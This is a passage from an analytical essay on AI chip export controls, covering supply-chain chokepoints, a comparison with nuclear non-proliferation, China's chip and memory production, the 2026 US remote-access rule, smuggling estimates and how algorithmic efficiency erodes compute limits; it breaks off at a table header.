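The Dutch government could therefore cut any country off from new EUV machines, and Germany could do the same by withholding the mirrors. Taiwan could refuse to fabricate chips, South Korea could withhold most of the HBM, and the United States could withhold Nvidia's chips. The United States also influences links in the supply chain that it does not own. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, it began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China.

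Refusing to sell AI chips would take effect sooner than refusing to sell the lithography machines used to make them. A data centre would go without new chips from its next order, while a chip factory could keep using its old machines and would fall behind over years.

### How well chips fit the four properties

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties that make an input governable. The market shares support their rating for concentrated supply, but the other three ratings need some qualification.

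A large cluster of AI chips is easy to detect, but a crate of them looks like any other electronics. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the chips use is even harder to track. Epoch AI estimated how much HBM is smuggled into China by looking for unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, and it calls the result highly speculative.

A chip's owner can prevent others from using it, but the manufacturer loses that power when it sells the chip. The new owner can then resell it or rent out its computing power to someone abroad.

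Chips are easy to count, but their combined capability is harder to measure than a stock of enriched uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 is the same whoever enriched it, while chips differ in both calculation speed and memory speed. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, but moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as the better version of the Ascend, the 950DT. If the 950DT costs half as much as the B300, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. A government that limits chips only by calculations per second would therefore underrate some chips that are quite good at tasks limited by memory speed.

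### Chips and enriched uranium compared

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | Mostly reactor fuel, at low enrichment | Almost any industry |
| Quantity in circulation | Inspectors account for it in kilograms; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form may be enough for a bomb | Millions of new chips a year; a frontier training run takes tens of thousands or more |
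| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No, the same chips can train one model after another |
| Obsolescence | None that matters; uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years | Newer chips overtake it within a few years, though it still works |
| Physical signature | Radioactivity, and particles that inspectors can find in dust | Heat and power use in a large cluster; almost nothing from a single chip |
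| Substitutes | Plutonium, and little else | Older or weaker chips in larger numbers, rented compute, better algorithms |
| Can anyone copy the finished product? | No, each bomb needs new material | Yes, a model is a file |

Chips become obsolete, which helps governments control them. The uranium that Iran had in June 2025 will be just as useful for a bomb in fifty years, but a stockpile of chips from 2025 will soon be far behind. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the generation before it. If chip controls fail one year, the failure therefore matters less later on, provided that the controls improve.

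Each bomb needs its own enriched uranium, but one training run can produce any number of copies of a model, which others can run without training their own. Running a copy takes few chips, so limiting chips is much better at preventing someone from training a model than from using one that already exists.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They see no such input for AI and give three differences between the technologies.

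The first difference is that AI has many more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while companies in every sector can use AI, mostly for purposes unrelated to weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) argues that there is a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessing, but no such line for AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

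Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the line is between peaceful and military nuclear technology, since the NPT permits both enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Their point about AI is sound, though. Supporters of compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling computing power, reply that they would regulate only very large clusters and leave most chip users alone. That would spare a university laboratory, but the largest clusters belong to ordinary commercial companies with millions of customers. Limiting those clusters would cost far more than limiting highly enriched uranium, so governments would find it harder to agree on the limits.

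Horowitz and Kahn also argue that it is harder to exclude people from AI. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, they say, whereas smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale despite tight controls. They expect the dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia to be temporary, and add that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. (How fast that need is falling is a separate question, and an important one.)

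This is the weakest part of their argument as far as production goes. Uranium ore is found in many countries, and enriched uranium is scarce because of the enrichment step. Kemp's $20 million enrichment plant would cost at most a tenth as much as one EUV machine. Smuggling also matters less for chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Someone competing for total computing power could accept a 3% leak, but a uranium supplier could not, because a few dozen kilograms may be enough for a bomb.

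The argument is much stronger for finished models. Horowitz and Kahn point out that models are software and that companies profit by making them widely available. If open-weight models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, they argue, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and there is no small group of companies to regulate. Klyman and Piliero share this worry, though they accept that finite physical inputs make both technologies controllable at first and that restrictions can limit who builds advanced models. Once a model exists, they think it is nearly impossible to stop it from spreading or being misused, and moving it attracts much less notice than moving reactors or centrifuges.

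The third difference is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn take this as another reason to drop the nuclear model, but it is arguably a reason to control chips. Slowing down a state that is building a bomb achieves little once the state succeeds. If every improvement in AI brings some advantage, however, a rival is worse off for as long as it has fewer chips. The argument fails for abilities that are dangerous once a model reaches a certain threshold, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, because a model that can do this stays just as dangerous when better models appear.

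The two sides disagree less about chips than the article's title suggests. Sastry and colleagues want to use compute to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who builds what, and when. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the country imposing them a limited time to act, and ask how it should use that time. They would rather work on standards, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, than on an "IAEA for AI". Klyman and Piliero want states to agree on limits to their behaviour, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Neither proposal requires a government to give up chip controls. How much the controls add depends largely on how long they remain effective, and so on how quickly China can replace each link in the chip supply chain.

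### How much of the chain China can replace

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is producing more of them every year, but the chips are weak. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 estimate matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Those 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6%.

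An earlier account of Huawei's plans, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, puts the 2026 total at up to 1.6 million dies, including some from inventory. Huawei's main AI chips contain two logic dies each, so this would mean about 800,000 chips, not 1.6 million. Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although it too depends on how many working dies its manufacturer can deliver.

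Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips still rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

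**Fabrication.** SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade.

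Defects are another problem, especially for big dies, because a larger area is more likely to contain a flaw. If 70% of the dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Huawei has moved to smaller dies, probably for this reason.

SMIC is expanding nonetheless. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated its capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a higher goal of 100,000 a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030. SemiAnalysis predicted that memory would soon replace SMIC as the main constraint on Huawei, and Epoch AI now finds that it has.

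In the third quarter of 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, had 9% of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers (The Korea Times, *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*, 2026). CXMT also plans a second factory in Beijing, which should bring its capacity close to Samsung's, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

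HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies, so experience making DRAM helps with HBM, but Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get domestically, down from 73 times in 2026. Huawei's weaker chips would then hold it back more than the shortage of memory. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

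China has only recently started making the advanced kind of DUV lithography machine that SMIC needs. A Shanghai company delivered the first five in July 2026 for trials at 28 nanometres, a much older generation of chip (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's production of five machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese companies do much better in tools for etching wafers and depositing material on them.

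China has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that produces the right light but had not made a working chip by August 2026. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly with components from older machines. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to Jacobs. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China was unlikely to have a machine fit for mass production even within ten years. His estimate is later partly because a machine that can run all day in a factory is much harder to build than a prototype that prints a few chips.

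Huawei also wants to fit more transistors in the same area without EUV, by stacking logic dies on top of each other. Its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, and it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031. Many of the tools for bonding the layers come from European companies and fall outside export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes some of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. However, large, hot AI dies are much harder to stack than two small phone dies, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

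Most of these estimates suggest that China will remain well behind in total computing power until at least 2030, but it may still have enough to train a particular model. Training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days, and Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to nearly nine times that many.

Huawei could already supply a training run of that size on paper, but half of its chips for 2026 have slow memory and suit the early stage of answering a request better than training. Its software is also immature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in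 Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them. If Huawei fixes the software, Chinese developers could train models of Grok 4's size on domestic chips well before China catches up in lithography or total chip output.

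## What have the US chip controls on China achieved?

Huawei makes so few good chips that Chinese developers still depend on American ones for much of their computing power. The US export controls have almost certainly left these developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. But their models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, and nobody knows how large the gap would be if Nvidia had sold freely in China.

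### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". From 2023, suppliers also needed a licence to send such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" based in China, a phrase lawyers were still arguing about three years later.

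The Biden administration went further in January 2025, just before it left office, with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with countries in tiers and controlled some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The administration never enforced it, and BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

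US policy on weaker chips changed direction more than once. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits and sold almost $18 billion worth to China before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises officials for taking months, despite warnings, to act against such chips, which are well suited to running models. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, but China in effect blocked that chip too.

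Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, which could lawfully buy the Nvidia chips that the Chinese companies could not. A new rule against this practice, called remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS wants to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

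### How much computing power the 2026 rule allows

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

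TPP stands for total processing performance, which BIS uses to measure how powerful a chip is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The bits are the length of the numbers that the chip works with. A chip gets through short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels this out. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure shows how many H100s it allows:

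12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for newer chips and finds that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough to cross the threshold.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives this hardware's full speed, 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, a common rule of thumb, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Over a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, a developer could train a model with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

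By Epoch AI's estimates, that is about half the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A Chinese developer that stayed under the threshold could not train a current frontier model in a useful amount of time, but it could run one, because a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Once a model is trained, the threshold limits how many customers a company can serve from one site.

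BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers" that share work as one system, so splitting a cluster between several buildings does not help. A company could still rent small, unconnected clusters from many providers. These would be adequate for answering users' questions but poor for training a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

### Checks on customers' customers

A chip supplier now has to find out who rents from the data centres it sells to. It must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any are ultimately Chinese-owned, and be able to give them to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships.

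The checks also extend to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can apply when a data centre serves a customer from an unrestricted country, if that customer is training models for a Chinese company. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs permission if it later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to BIS guidance described by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

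Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sold and to whom, according to a second National Law Review summary (2026). Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Other countries could be added. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion.

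The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content without generating any. The same chips can also train a language model, and BIS would have to work out from outside which a customer was doing. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk thinks the company is ByteDance.

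### Does BIS have the authority?

Export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology that leave the country. Someone who rents a chip receives none of these. BIS used to tell cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have explicitly given it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*, but the Senate did not act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

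BIS has written its rules to avoid the problem by attaching the licence to the chip. A supplier may not ship the chip to a data centre that serves prohibited customers, and if the data centre's customers change later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. The shipping restriction looks like ordinary export control. Treating a change of customers as a transfer is probably easier to challenge in court, because the chip doesn't move and its owner may be a foreign company that took no part in the original export.

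BIS also now holds that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves, though many of them had reasonably believed for three years that such rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

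Congress could settle much of the dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

### Licensed sales

The H20s that China imported before the ban had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Licensed sales since then have added much less than people might expect from the political argument over them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

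Lau and colleagues cite licensing records, released by a House committee chairman on 19 November, showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if most of the chips were H200s, delivering them all would have raised the computing power inside China to about two-fifths above its end-2025 level.

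China's own policy therefore did as much as American policy to keep these chips out, but the Chinese policy may not last. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, from which China could let them in gradually.

Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, which the controls allow. These cards are mostly useful for simpler parts of running a model.

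### Diversion

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) sets out the two separate calculations behind Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first starts from cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips left the lawful supply chain. These total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then discounts for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which gives around 530,000. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal, and multiplies the number of sellers by what each probably sells, which gives around 700,000.

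Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere between 10% and 80%. It borrows its middle value partly from research on tax evasion. Other published estimates are lower, but fall well within the range:

| Year | Earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), Center for a New American Security | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
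| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These three estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from the same study. If that study is wrong about the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

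Diversion roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The H20 ban contributed to the increase by making smuggling more profitable. Large operations seem to matter much more than small ones. Two alleged schemes, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in the cases that Epoch AI lists. If governments look for operations of this size, they can find them more easily than a trader carrying chips in a suitcase.

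### Offshore rental

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, out of a total Chinese supply of 4.6 million. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports this estimate and the institute's forecast that rentals will reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. That would raise the rented share of China's compute from under a quarter to nearly a third. The institute made the forecast before BIS issued the new rule, which is meant to prevent roughly this growth.

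ChinaTalk puts the rented share today at about a fifth, or a third counting only clusters good enough to train the most advanced models. The second figure is higher because the rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. Both figures could be far off, because outsiders know little about who rents which chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is all the capacity that Chinese customers could be using, and the true number is probably near the bottom of the range.

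Rental is easier to stop than smuggling, at least in principle, because a rented chip stays in a building that anyone can find and its owner can cut off the customer. The known sites are also few, with three in Johor holding about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay Chinese developers by a little over a month in reaching a given level of frontier compute. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

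The rule could also make Chinese compute harder to track. A data centre that rents to Tencent has a contract and a customer record. If that demand moves to smuggled chips or to intermediaries in other countries, the United States may delay China a little and know less about what compute China has. According to HeadTopics, traders in China's grey market began stockpiling chips before the rule appeared because they expected a crackdown.

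### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but when Nvidia counted the equipment at the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. IAEA inspectors compare records with physical counts of nuclear material in the same way, but here the seller did the counting. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that any processors went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies illegal diversion.

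Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found Commerce Department agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, about a year after the handover, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. By then Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

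A criminal inquiry can be a good reason to delay blacklisting a company, though outsiders cannot tell whether it was the reason here. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a blacklisting that comes a year late leaves the company with most of the benefit. Blacklisting does not end purchases either. HeadTopics reports that procurement records show a blacklisted Chinese university with military ties bought H200 chips in October 2026.

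The same agency must now enforce a far more complicated rule. It expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and has published no criteria for deciding them. Its staff must judge whether a customer list is accurate, whether an intermediary is working for someone else, and whether a system described as a recommender does anything else. ChinaTalk, which calls the rule a landmark, doubts that Commerce will enforce it. BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

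The companies may restrict some Chinese access to chips themselves. Nvidia has told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In early November, before the new rule existed, Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

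### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put China's share of advanced AI chips at about 15% in 2024 and the American share at 75%. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share fell. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

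In April 2026 two ChinaTalk analysts used separate methods to estimate China's total AI compute, including rented chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known source of chips and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis worked from what Chinese companies do with their chips and reached almost the same number. The second method depends heavily on the share of China's chips in use at any moment, which the author guesses is 20%, within a plausible range of 10% to 30%. At 10% the estimate would be about 5.6 million, and at 30% about 1.9 million. The author admits that the match between the two estimates may be luck.

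Prices are firmer evidence that the controls restrict China's supply of chips. A rack of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Buyers would not pay almost five times the normal price if the chips were easy to smuggle in or replace with a local product.

Chinese companies describe the shortage in similar terms. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Zhipu expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the American restrictions could delay the release until 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company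 lost all its overseas compute.

Most of these statements are predictions about the new rule, and some come from unnamed sources. A company that is late with a model also has a reason to blame the US controls. But listed companies have little to gain from telling investors that they cannot get what they need, so the statements from Tencent and Alibaba deserve some weight.

### How far behind Chinese models are

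Two government assessments give only part of the answer, because both cover only cyber abilities. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and found it well below the latest American frontier models. In August, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models. Some of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries in cyber abilities, but not in mathematics or biology.

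The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability by combining results from many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress used the same index and found a current gap of about six and a half months.

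That lead is surprisingly small given the institute's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up roughly half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

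If the institute is right, chip controls and the protection of American models depend on each other, because more compute lengthens American developers' lead while selling access to the resulting models shortens it. However, the 13-month figure comes from a statistical relationship between compute and test scores, and the institute attributes the shortfall to distillation without having observed most of that distillation. Better algorithms in China would produce the same shortfall.

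RAND gives another reason why the effects of a chip shortage may not show up in the best models. Export controls can affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A company that is short of chips can still concentrate them on its most important model, but this leaves fewer for experiments and customers. The country also has fewer companies that can compete. A ranking of the best models would not show most of this damage.

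### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, think the United States would do better to keep selling chips to China. They argue that Chinese companies have little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips while they can buy Nvidia's, and that cutting them off sends their money and engineers to Huawei. Over time, they think, China will build a chip industry that American rules can't restrict, and the United States will lose both revenue and leverage.

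Chinese chipmakers are gaining share in their home market. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. That would be a notable change for DeepSeek, which had to abandon Huawei's chips when it trained R2. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

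However, market share is a misleading measure here. If Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips, and 90% of a small supply may be less compute than 40% of a large one. The Council on Foreign Relations looks at total output instead. Under assumptions it considers very generous to Huawei, including two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster. Separate restrictions on chipmaking machines help keep Huawei's output low, and the United States could allow sales of finished chips to China without lifting them.

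China's response to the H20 and H200 also weakens the critics' case. The United States offered to sell the chips, but the Chinese government discouraged or blocked purchases to help its own chipmakers. At least by 2025, selling China more American chips was not a reliable way to keep it dependent on them. Critics can reply that China learned from four years of bans and reversals not to rely on American suppliers, and that a steadier policy before 2022 might have had a different result. That is possible, but the United States can no longer choose that policy.

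The two sides mostly disagree about timing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. That trade-off is worth accepting if the next two or three years of AI development will matter most, but it is more worrying if the contest will last twenty years.

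### The missing comparison

Measuring what the controls have achieved requires comparing China today with a China that could buy any chips it wanted. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. Nobody has made a similar estimate of how the controls have affected the quality of Chinese models.

Part of the American lead would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud and internet companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. This gap of more than seven to one could account for a good part of the sixteenfold lead in training compute. But Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls are one cause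 of the spending gap.

The chip shortage may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of the computing power that its American rivals use. Perhaps it would have found the same methods with plenty of chips, since saving compute is profitable for everyone. If the shortage did force the discovery, it offset part of the lead that the controls had created, and DeepSeek's published methods helped American companies as well.

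The new rule may offer a better test than anything so far, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt its chips. If BIS enforces the rule and Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two during 2027, they were probably relying on rented compute to keep up. The comparison will still be imperfect, because Zhipu is already late and American developers began cracking down on distillation at about the same time, which should slow some of the same companies.

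## How long does a limit on computing power last?

The US chip controls limit how much compute Chinese developers have, but this limit weakens over time even if nobody smuggles chips, because developers can do more with the same amount of compute each year. Training a model to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall. The rest came from gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers make these gains by designing better networks, such as the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM in language models. They also choose better training data and give models further training to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small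 model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does far better on a broad test of exam questions.

### Calculating the wait

Suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a developer needs 1/gᵗ of the original amount. Someone with a hundredth of the original compute can therefore train the model once gᵗ reaches 100, which takes

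t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years

If g is 3, this is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years.

Someone with a fixed dollar budget waits less, because chips also get cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. More recent figures are similar, at 1.5 in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and 1.3 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The last column of the table multiplies g by 1.4.

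| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until a hundredth of the compute is enough | Years until a hundredth of the money is enough |
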